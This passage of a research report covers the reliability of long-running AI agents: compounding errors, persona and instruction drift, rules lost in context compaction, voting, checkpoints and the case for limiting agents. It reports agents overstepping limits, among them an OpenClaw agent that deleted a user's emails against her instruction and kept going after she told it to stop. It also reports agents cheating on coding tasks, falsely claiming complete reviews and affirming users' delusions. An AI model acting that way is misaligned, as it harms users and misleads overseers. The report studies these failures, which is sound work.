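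*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found leading models "effectively penalty-blind" when the prompt stated the penalty for wrong answers. Including the penalty in training worked better, and models trained with a larger penalty became more cautious, including on medical questions. However, separate models trained for fixed penalties did better than one model meant to adjust to any penalty, so a developer would have to know roughly how heavily to penalize mistakes before training.

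### How often current models guess

Some of the newest models still guess a great deal. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a firm that compares AI models, asks factual questions on subjects including health, law and business. It reports a "hallucination rate", which is better understood as a guessing rate:

Guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partial + declined answers)

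The guessing rate excludes questions the model answers correctly. A model with a guessing rate of 50% therefore gives wrong answers to half of the remaining questions, not half of all questions.

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 50% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

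A low guessing rate does not mean a model knows more. The table combines the guessing rates with the published accuracy and net scores, where the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The last column shows the score if each wrong answer subtracted ten points instead of one. Some of the figures are calculated from the others and are approximate.

| Model | Right answers | Guessing rate | Wrong answers, out of all questions | Net score | Score if a wrong answer costs ten points |
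|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 57% | 12% | 67 | −41 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 | −108 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 54 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 46 | 27 |

Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest of the four models when each wrong answer cancels out one right answer. When the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about three times the credit for a right one, both Gemini models score higher. Claude Fable 5.2 may therefore be a poor choice for tasks where errors are dangerous, such as checking drug interactions, even though it gets more answers right.

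These figures measure what models remember, and a working agent can often look things up. But an agent that doesn't notice a gap in its knowledge has no reason to search, and in a long job its later work builds on its guess. Artificial Analysis scores legal work with this in mind, using its version of a test from Harvey, a legal AI company, with 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. A document that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

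### When every attempt has to succeed

Average accuracy also doesn't show how consistently a system can repeat a success. A payroll agent that gets 90% of its monthly runs right still fails about once a year. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a measure of consistency called pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds at a given task with probability p and the attempts are independent, its pass^k on that task is p^k. This is the same formula as p^t for a chain of steps, except that k counts whole attempts.

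An agent with a 90% chance on every task has a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or 43%. Another agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest. Its average is also 90%, but its pass^8 is

½ × 1^8 + ½ × 0.8^8 = 0.58

or 58%. Programmers often report pass@k instead, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That makes sense when software can test every attempt and keep the one that works, but it is no help if the first attempt has already refunded the wrong customer.

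| Chance of success | Average | All eight attempts succeed | At least one of eight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 43% | Nearly 100% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the rest | 90% | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that uneven success rates can raise pass^k above what the average alone would give, but cannot lower it. This advantage applies only when an agent repeats the same task. Each of the three agents in the table would have a 43% chance of completing all of eight different tasks picked at random. The uneven agents are safer only if somebody knows which tasks they fail and gives those tasks to a person.

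Measuring pass^k takes many runs. Raising the observed success rate to the power k tends to overstate it, so τ-bench instead counts how many groups of k attempts contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. For 18 successes in 20 attempts, this gives a pass^8 of 35%, compared with 43% from the simple method. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times to get enough data, and checked the final state of the database after each run. By contrast, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) complains that agent scores too often come from a single run, which cannot show whether a success would repeat.

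### Reliability apart from accuracy

In safety-critical engineering, regulators examine more than a system's average performance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They define reliability more broadly than the probability of doing a task correctly each time, using 12 measures that cover whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, copes with reworded requests and faulty tools, can tell when it has probably failed, and limits the damage when it does fail.

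The researchers ran each model five times on each of 165 GAIA research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, after removing 24 other airline tasks that contained errors. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. Reliability rose moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA.

Agents handled broken tools fairly well, but many were sensitive to harmless changes in wording. Newer models' confidence matched their average accuracy more closely, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

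Part of the slow progress may come from how the researchers measure consistency. For a task with success rate p, the score is

(2p − 1)²

The consistency score is 1 both for an agent that always succeeds and for one that always fails. If an agent improves from never solving a task to solving it four times in five, its score drops from 1 to 0.36, even though any user would prefer the improved agent. The score can therefore stay flat even when the chance of getting a task right every time rises a lot. The finding that success on one run often doesn't repeat is more solid, because it doesn't depend on combining the measures into one score.

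The safety results were more encouraging. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common type of violation for every model. An AI judge identified the violations, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score so that good results on other measures don't obscure rare disasters. But their safety score is also an average, calculated as 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity. An agent that causes a disaster (severity 1) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that makes a minor slip (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks. A hospital or a bank would need to see the violation rate and the severity separately.

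The tests are also far too small to establish the safety record that other industries demand. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Each model attempted each of 26 tasks five times, for 130 runs. Even if all 130 runs were independent and none failed, a tester could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 2.3%.

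## Whether instructions and safety training hold over long sessions

A rule violation, like any other error, is more likely to occur in a longer session, even if the chance of one at each step stays the same. To show that models follow rules less reliably as a session goes on, just as their task performance often declines, researchers have to find that violations become more frequent per step, or that the same request gets a worse response later in a session.

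Four processes can cause a model to stop following an instruction during a long session. Suppose a shop tells its support agent never to refund more than $100. The instruction can lose influence as more text follows it. The agent's role can drift, so that after fifty friendly messages it behaves more like the customer's friend than the shop's employee. The agent can follow its own earlier concessions, so that a refund of $110 leads to one of $150. Compaction can also delete the rule.

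Compaction cannot delete safety training, but a long conversation can still change how a trained model behaves.

### Instructions that lose influence

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had pairs of chatbots talk to each other, each with its own instruction. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5, both long obsolete, drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

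The researchers attribute this partly to "attention decay". If a network spread its attention evenly, a 200-token instruction would get 10% of it in a 2,000-token context and 0.2% in a 100,000-token one. Real networks spread it unevenly, so an instruction can keep a much larger share. Distance may not be the only cause, because each chatbot was also reading text from a partner with its own instruction to follow.

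Agents can drift from a goal as well as from a style. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then either exposed them to competing goals or had them first pursue another goal as a means to the main one. In the second case, for example, an agent that must raise money before starting its main job might keep raising money after it has enough. The researchers measured how far each agent's behaviour departed from a neutral baseline.

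All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period while under pressure to pursue another goal, though some drifted much less than others. The researchers found evidence that agents become more likely to continue existing patterns as the context grows, which would explain why they struggle to stop raising money after doing it for a long time. But the tests applied pressure deliberately, so they don't show how much an agent drifts without a competing goal.

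More recent models have had a related problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. The post gives no figures for either the problem or the improvement.

### Roles that drift

A model can lose its assigned persona and still follow other instructions. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues gave seven models personas and held conversations of more than 100 rounds with them. The models gradually lost the persona's knowledge and style, and stepped out of character more often. The decline was steeper in conversations with a task to complete than in conversations about the persona. Accuracy on IFBench, a test of following general instructions, fluctuated but mostly did not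 change significantly.

In the conversations about the persona, the quality of the models' general answers also moved closer to that of the same models without a persona. Models therefore seem to gradually drop an assigned role and return to their default behaviour, which in a commercial chatbot is usually safer than the role.

The helpful character that a chatbot plays when nobody assigns it another one can drift too. A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in space. *The Assistant Axis*, a January 2026 paper from the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, identifies a direction in that space that corresponds to this default character. A model's position along that direction indicates how far it has moved from the character.

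PPC Land reports that the researchers simulated thousands of conversations about coding, writing, therapy-like subjects and philosophy. Some kinds of ordinary conversation moved models away from the assistant end without anyone trying to, so the subject of a conversation matters as well as its length. The researchers call the models' position "somewhat fragile".

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared six conditions, with 200 simulated conversations in each. Without reminders, the average persona score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. Repeating the full persona description at set points raised the final score only to 13.2. Reminders about the particular behaviour that had slipped worked much better, cutting the rate of decline by 87%. This suggests that distance from the instruction is not the only cause of the decline, because repeating the instruction should then have helped more.

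A reminder can also improve a model's behaviour without restoring its persona. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions, tested a reminder of about 78 tokens that identified the model as an AI assistant and included an example of the required format. The reminder raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four strict formats that the example did not cover, but a placebo with the same structure and no mention of the persona raised it just as much.

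Other evidence suggests that a model can keep its role as long as the role's description stays in place. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigated an always-on agent that had lost its identity. When its standing instructions contained the persona, the agent passed all 46 tests, including a replay of the conversation where it had originally failed. Increasing the number of repeated exchanges from one to 15 did not make failure more likely.

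Removing the persona from the standing instructions made the agent vulnerable to losing it, but the recent conversation could still preserve it. None of 20 sessions lost the persona when the agent had just had a conversation with a person that was full of references to it. When a single automated check-in message replaced that conversation, all ten sessions showed some failure, and eight visibly lost the persona. The samples are small and 15 exchanges is not a long session, but the results show how a missing instruction can look like gradual forgetting.

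AI companions have to keep up a role over many separate conversations. ANCHOR, a July 2026 study by Venkit and colleagues, tested this in 2,008 conversations with 27 personas, nine schedules of contact and three kinds of memory. *RealCompanion* (2026), a later benchmark based on real conversations, gives ANCHOR's average "trajectory accuracy" as 44.4%. The companions recalled the user's state about as accurately as if they had guessed among four options, and none of the three kinds of memory fixed either problem. These scores are poor, but they are averages over many conversations, so they don't show how much a companion got worse with time or how often it broke a safety rule.

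### Following earlier concessions

Models can also abandon a correct answer when a user keeps repeating a false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users repeated false statements, such as that a square has five sides. The seven models affirmed the statement in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it.

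The model's own replies may contribute to this. Once it has agreed with a false claim, that agreement is part of the text it continues from, much like the wrong totals in experiments on self-conditioning. A small exploratory test in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation* (Luthra, 2026) is consistent with this idea. Models that had affirmed a simulated user's delusions could correctly criticise the same claims outside the conversation. Prompts to be honest produced some pushback, but the models went back to affirming the claims within a few turns.

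Luthra suggests that the model's earlier affirmations outweighed the brief corrections, but did not test this explanation. The simulated user returned to the same claims after each correction, so this pressure alone might explain the relapse. A better test would keep the user's messages the same and replace the model's earlier affirmations with neutral replies. Luthra also ran most of the interventions on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

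*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) prompted models with 589 real conversation histories from 18 people. Longer histories substantially increased the rate of harmful responses, and newer or larger models were not consistently better.

Models can also become more cautious as a conversation gets longer. 404 Media reports on a study that tested five models in conversations with someone who showed signs of delusion, and found this pattern in the models that scored higher on safety. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest, while Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst. The added caution is plausible because a longer history contains more signs that the person is unwell. But it also contains more of the model's earlier agreement, and which has more influence probably depends on how the developer trained the model.

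### What OpenAI said and what it changed

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safety rules after many more messages. OpenAI did not say how often this happened. The model's weights don't change during a conversation, so "degrade" must mean that the training had less effect on the answers.

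OpenAI later updated GPT-5 and said the model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. With the update, the share of suitable responses to messages about suicide rose from 77% to 91%.

A further update in May 2026 trained ChatGPT to notice risks that emerge gradually. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. It gives no starting rates, but a rate that rises by half cannot have started above 67%, or it would now exceed 100%. So before the update, the model must have failed at least a third of the suicide and self-harm tests.

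OpenAI designed those tests to be hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, and we can't compare the result directly with the earlier 95%. Both figures come from OpenAI's own tests. They are good evidence that training can improve safety in long conversations, but weak evidence about how often the safeguards still fail.

The May update also introduced short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to another. A model writes them only in rare, high-risk cases. A summary written to preserve warnings can therefore make a model more careful, but most compaction is meant to let the agent continue its task.

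### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, but to take no action until she told it to. The agent, which ran on the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, started deleting emails anyway. Yue sent several messages telling it to stop, then ran to her computer, as Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

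Yue said the agent had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In a post quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during compaction. Goldman says the agent deleted the whole inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that it attempted to delete emails.

These accounts all rely on Yue's own posts, and she was not certain of the full cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier removed instructions for the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. Losing the original instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after it received new messages to stop.

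In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned the incident into an experiment. They told an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but not carry them out, and compacted the agent's context when it passed 100,000 tokens. They then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, so the instruction had held over a long context. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of these, the summary had omitted the instruction. The summary omitted it in 75 sessions overall, so the agent deleted emails in 37% of them, compared with two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the instruction. The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five versions of the final message, so they were not fully independent, but the difference between the two groups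 is large.

Repeating the instruction straight after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summary may also have caused deletions in other ways. In one session, it described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, although the user had only asked for suggestions. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a prediction of what the session will need next. It is also a new text, so it can change what seems settled and how much caution seems necessary.

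### How many rules survive compaction

Estimates of how many rules survive vary widely. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt that explicitly asked it to keep safety rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on long coding tasks and separately examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents.

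| Study | Rules tested | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | User rules inserted into long sessions | 17% on average |
| Wang and colleagues | Requirements already present in coding tasks | At most 28.6% |
| *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* | Safety rules | 53% after one compaction, 10% after five |
| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating | About 69% after one compaction, 36% after ten |
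| Salle and colleagues | Users' requirements in real coding sessions | 81% |

Much of the variation comes from what the researchers tested. Wang and colleagues usually stated each rule once, at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and mostly used small or open models to write the summaries. Some of their methods did not use a language model to summarise, and these kept almost none of the rules. With only 10,000 tokens of agent work to summarise, the better methods kept about 90% of the rules. Real users may repeat a rule or state it late in the session, and both make it more likely to be kept.

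The 81% figure for real sessions combines kinds of instruction that compaction affected differently. Compaction dropped only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover requirements about what to build from its own files, because half-finished software shows what it is supposed to become. The files would not show, for example, that the user said not to touch the payment system.

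Models also differ greatly in how many rules their summaries drop. On average, a summary by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 of the three rules against cheating, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though they were all prompted to keep constraints. Once a summary drops a rule, later summaries have no way to restore it. But the decline over repeated compactions may look steeper than it is for any one model, because the two GPT models, which lost more rules, compacted very often at the lowest threshold and so may have written most of the later summaries.

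More frequent compaction barely changed the newest models' task performance. A company that monitors only its agents' task scores could therefore fail to notice that the agents have lost its rules.

### Where the rule is kept

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) compares rules that a model learns in training with rules that exist only in its context. Chen ran seven models through short agent sessions. In one, a company forbids sending email outside its domain, and a user later asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. While the rule was in context, no model broke it in any session. After one compaction, models broke the rules in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when they had never received any rules.

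To check whether the missing rules caused the violations, Chen edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rules in 60% of sessions when the summary left them out and in none when Chen put them back. It also obeyed them when given a full history of 5,900 tokens. That history is too short to show whether a model follows rules less reliably over a long session, but the experiment shows that deleting a rule can cause violations even in a short one.

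The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of sessions when it worked from its own summary and in 53% when it worked from one written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short, which probably raised these rates. Allowing 300 words instead of 15 reduced violations from 28% to 7%.

Compaction increased violations much less for rules that overlap with safety training. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only six for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as protecting personal data. Violations of one such norm, against running destructive commands on a live database, still rose by 14 points. Compaction did not increase violations of company rules when they were in the system message, a block of standing instructions that the software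 kept out of the compaction.

A model may stop following a rule over longer and harder work even when the rule is still in its context. In Salle and colleagues' coding tasks, some agents started cheating before the first compaction, when they still had the full text of the rules against it.

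## Methods that keep long work on track

A model that gets 99% of its steps right can still finish a long job if something catches the other 1%. Voting, outside tests, checkpoints and fresh starts can all catch mistakes, though each suits a different kind. Compaction and external notes instead carry the state of the work forward when the context can't hold all of it.

### Voting on every step

With a step accuracy of 99% and no way to recover from errors, an agent completes 1,000 steps with probability 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%. Suppose the software instead collects five independent attempts at every step and uses the majority answer. In the worst case, all the wrong attempts agree with each other, and the step fails if at least three of the five are wrong:

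P(step fails) = 10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

One failure in 100,000 steps gives a 99% chance of completing all 1,000, for five times the cost.

The software has to take a majority vote at each step rather than once at the end of the run. If five agents each worked through all 1,000 steps alone, almost certainly none would get everything right, so there would be no correct answer to choose at the end.

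The calculation also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose that every attempt fails on the same one step in a thousand, and that random errors make up the rest of the 1% error rate. The table gives the chance of completing 1,000 steps.

| Attempts per step | All errors independent | One error in ten shared by every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% |
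| 9 | Over 99.9% | 37% |

Adding more votes cannot raise the result above 37%, because voting removes variance but not bias, as averaging did in the experiments of Hägele and colleagues. Voting lowers accuracy on a step that the model gets wrong more often than right. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote of five attempts is right only 32% of the time.

### A million moves without an error

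Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this method to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, with a system called MAKER. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made all of them correctly.

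The system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before it answers. Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt gave the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model replied with the next move and the new position. For each move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If an attempt is right with probability p and all wrong attempts agree, the right answer wins a race to a lead of k votes with probability

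P(right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

The required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task. At a 1% error rate, a 90% chance of finishing without a mistake requires a lead of two votes for 1,000 steps, four for a million and five for a billion.

The software also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Most answers had an error rate of around one in a thousand, but the rate was nearer one in ten for answers longer than about 700 tokens. This filter reduced how often the first two votes on a move were both wrong.

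One move still needed 18 votes. In both sample wrong answers for that move, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be the top disk on a peg when the top disk was disk 2. It then wrote the resulting position differently in each answer, which split the wrong votes and made it easier for the right answer to pull ahead.

The full run took more than three million calls to gpt-4.1-mini. Meyerson and colleagues estimate that choosing this model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

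MAKER also comes close to an experiment missing from the research on rising error rates, since each call started with the correct position and no history. In the preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks increased. For this puzzle at least, a longer task did not make each step harder without the accumulated text.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Under the supplied strategy, the model moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other move, and otherwise makes the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. Every step therefore has exactly one right answer, and the information the model needs fits in a few lines. The paper acknowledges that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle too. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the company's own account of the work, describes it as "flawless execution of a known plan"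 and leaves planning to future work.

A lawyer preparing a case has no such plan to follow. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version in which models also decide how to divide the problem. It solved every test multiplication of two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six digits. This is promising, but multiplication is still far from open-ended work.

### When voters share their mistakes

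Using models from different companies might seem to make their errors independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families, which had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of independent votes that a panel of k models is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two models' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the errors had been independent, and its best single member did almost as well alone. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 questions. The right answer here was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements, but Kohli found that the difficulty of the questions explained only 7% of the shortfall.

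The same problem occurs on questions with definite answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Voting also needs answers that software can compare. Two correct programs may have almost no code in common, so counting identical answers would not show that they agree. *DIANOIA* (2026) reports that voting over five samples added only two percentage points on a set of short programming problems. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a study of ten agents in which running several attempts did not reliably help, because the agents could not tell which attempt had succeeded.

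### Checks from outside

A test can identify the successful attempt without a vote. It can also catch an error that every attempt shares, unless the test contains the same mistake. For example, converting a ledger to euros and back at the same wrong rate won't show that the rate is wrong.

Agents already check their own work, with mixed results. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents that worked through the command line checked their finished answers in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, it was right 93% of the time. But many wrong answers passed, and the agents repaired only 49% of the errors their checks correctly exposed, ranging from 24% to 76% across models.

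A good test helps much less when the agent repairs errors poorly. An agent with a 1% error rate per step has a 50% horizon of 69 steps. A test that catches 80% of errors would raise that horizon to 346 steps if the agent repaired every error it caught, but to only 115 if it repaired half of them.

Wang and colleagues, who traced failed multi-agent runs back to their earliest fault, collect other evidence that agents are weak checkers. In one experiment they cite, agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. In another, coding agents skipped files they were asked to review in 68% of runs. In four-fifths of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files.

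A separate checker does better than a model that checks its own work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) studied a business agent in a loop where a program recalculates the agent's results, then reads them back through separate code. The paper found that a model judging its own work did worse than an independent observer, even when the model had the recalculated results. The read-back was the most important part of the loop, presumably because it checks what the agent saved rather than what it meant to save.

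Such checks need a result that somebody can specify in advance, which is easy for a ledger total but hard for a research plan. For example, checking the numbers in Claude Fable 5.1's chart for Epoch AI would not have revealed that the chart had too much in it.

### Returning to a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved state of the work that the agent can return to when a check finds an error. Suppose a 1,000-step job has a 1% error rate per step, and a perfect test at the end sends the agent back to the beginning if anything is wrong. The agent would take about 23 million steps on average to finish. If it instead ran the test every ten steps and saved a checkpoint each time the work passed, it would need about 1,100.

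Checkpoints' ability to save work depends on finding errors before the next checkpoint. In the runs that Wang and colleagues traced, the median error stayed hidden for two-thirds of the run after it occurred, so the latest checkpoints would often have contained the error.

An agent also has to restore its context along with its files, because otherwise the context still describes work that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) presents a system that restores both and lets the agent pick the checkpoint when it judges further progress unlikely. This depends on the agent noticing that it has gone wrong, which it may not do.

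Restoring everything erases the agent's record of its failure, so the agent may repeat it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) restores the earlier state but keeps reusable lessons from the abandoned attempt. This modestly raised average success rates, by up to 6.6 percentage points over comparable methods. However, the lessons can be wrong, in which case the agent carries its mistake back to the checkpoint.

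Checkpoints work only for actions that the software can undo. It can restore a deleted file from a copy, but it can't recall an email or, often, a payment. Actions it can't undo have to be checked beforehand.

### Starting again from a clean statement

When the problem is in the conversation and not in the files, clearing the conversation history may be enough. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) tested ways to restore a model's normal answers after a user had pressed false claims on it. Telling the model to disregard the earlier discussion often failed while it remained in the context. Deleting or cutting the history restored normal answers in all 14 pairs tested. Replacing the history with a neutral summary worked in 11 pairs, and rebuilding the facts from scratch in 12. Removing only the most forceful message barely helped.

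A similar method works for tasks that arrive in pieces. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) used the kind of split task on which Laban and colleagues had found large losses. Replacing the model's full history with a clean context improved its accuracy in 33 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 16 points.

A user can also keep the history and restate the whole task at the end. This recovered only part of the loss in Laban and colleagues' tests, but most of it in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), where models answered questions from documents that a search engine had found. In that setting, though, a long restatement can make a worse search query than a short question.

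Starting with a fresh context removes old guesses, errors and competing text, so it addresses self-conditioning, which reasoning partly cures. The agent then needs a complete and correct description of the current state of the work. Without one, it loses notes it still needs, which probably happened with Mittal's shortened contexts.

### How much work survives compaction

In compaction, a model writes a clean statement of the work so far, and the task restarts from that statement. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that agents now compact routinely, well before the context window is full.

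Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how often an agent can still finish a task after its history is replaced with a summary. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped one successful run of each partway through, and had one of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The same agent then continued from the summary. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve.

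The loss depended on the kind of work and when compaction happened. The table gives average success rates for web research and coding.

| Share of the run completed | Research, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, saved files only | Coding, back to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

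A research agent's findings exist only in its context, so compacting later can lose more of them. A coding agent's progress is in its files, and at the 25% point it did slightly better with the files alone than with the files and a summary.

The test compressed the history severely and allowed the agent only as many further actions as the original run had used. Runs vary in length, so an agent with its full history would sometimes have run out of actions too. The figures therefore probably overstate the damage from compaction alone.

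Among the failed runs, agents repeated more finished work when their summaries left out something critical. Other summaries presented a tentative finding as settled, which was more common when the agent stopped early with a wrong result than when it ran out of actions. These wrong results are harder to notice because the agent appears to have finished.

Salle and colleagues found much smaller effects in coding and research jobs that lasted up to ten hours. Their agents could reread their own files and had no such tight limit on actions. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted their context at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Early compaction hurt the older GPT-5.3-Codex more. On a test of reproducing machine-learning papers, it scored about 0.60 with later compaction and 0.38 with the earliest. The test covered only three papers with two runs each, so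 the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

The quality of the summary also mattered for GPT-5.4, whose score on the same test fell from 0.59 to 0.43 when Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, wrote the summaries. Opus 4.6 was largely unaffected. Developers can also train models to summarize their work. *CompactionRL* (2026) included compaction in reinforcement learning and reports consistent gains on long coding tasks.

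External memory has helped less than one might expect. Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file before each compaction and told the agent where to find it. This helped none of the models, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell further, to about 0.24. The notepad in the tests by Khanal and colleagues did not help either. The files that do help contain the work itself, so the agent has to open them anyway to continue.

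Another way to keep the main context short is to give parts of the job to other agents that report back. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) argues that this loses information at every handoff. The paper estimates from records of agents in use that a finding survives a summary 57% of the time and that agents misunderstand one instruction in 16. At those rates, adding a layer of helpers would keep about 54% of the findings that a single agent would keep. In return, the main agent has far fewer chances for error. If 400 findings are split among 20 helpers, it reads only 20 reports, and a helper's confusion mostly disappears when its context is discarded.

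The 57% figure probably makes the loss look worse than it was. He counted a search result as surviving only if the agent's next message mentioned it, but a good researcher ignores many search results on purpose. MAKER avoided the loss altogether because each call passed on the exact position of 20 disks. Most long tasks have no state that compact, so somebody has to decide what information the next agent needs.

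## Whether unreliability makes constraints prudent

Votes, tests and fresh starts reduce an agent's mistakes, but some always remain in open-ended work, where nobody can specify the right result in advance. A company can also limit what the agent does alone, so that the remaining mistakes do less harm. The argument for such limits has four premises:

1. An agent is more likely to make an error the longer it works.
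2. It often does not notice the error.
3. Some of its actions are irreversible.
4. A limit costs less than the harm it prevents.

If all four premises hold, limiting long-running agents is prudent. The argument does not assume the agent has bad intentions. Companies restrict honest employees for the same reason, for example by requiring a second signature on large payments.

### Length and unnoticed errors

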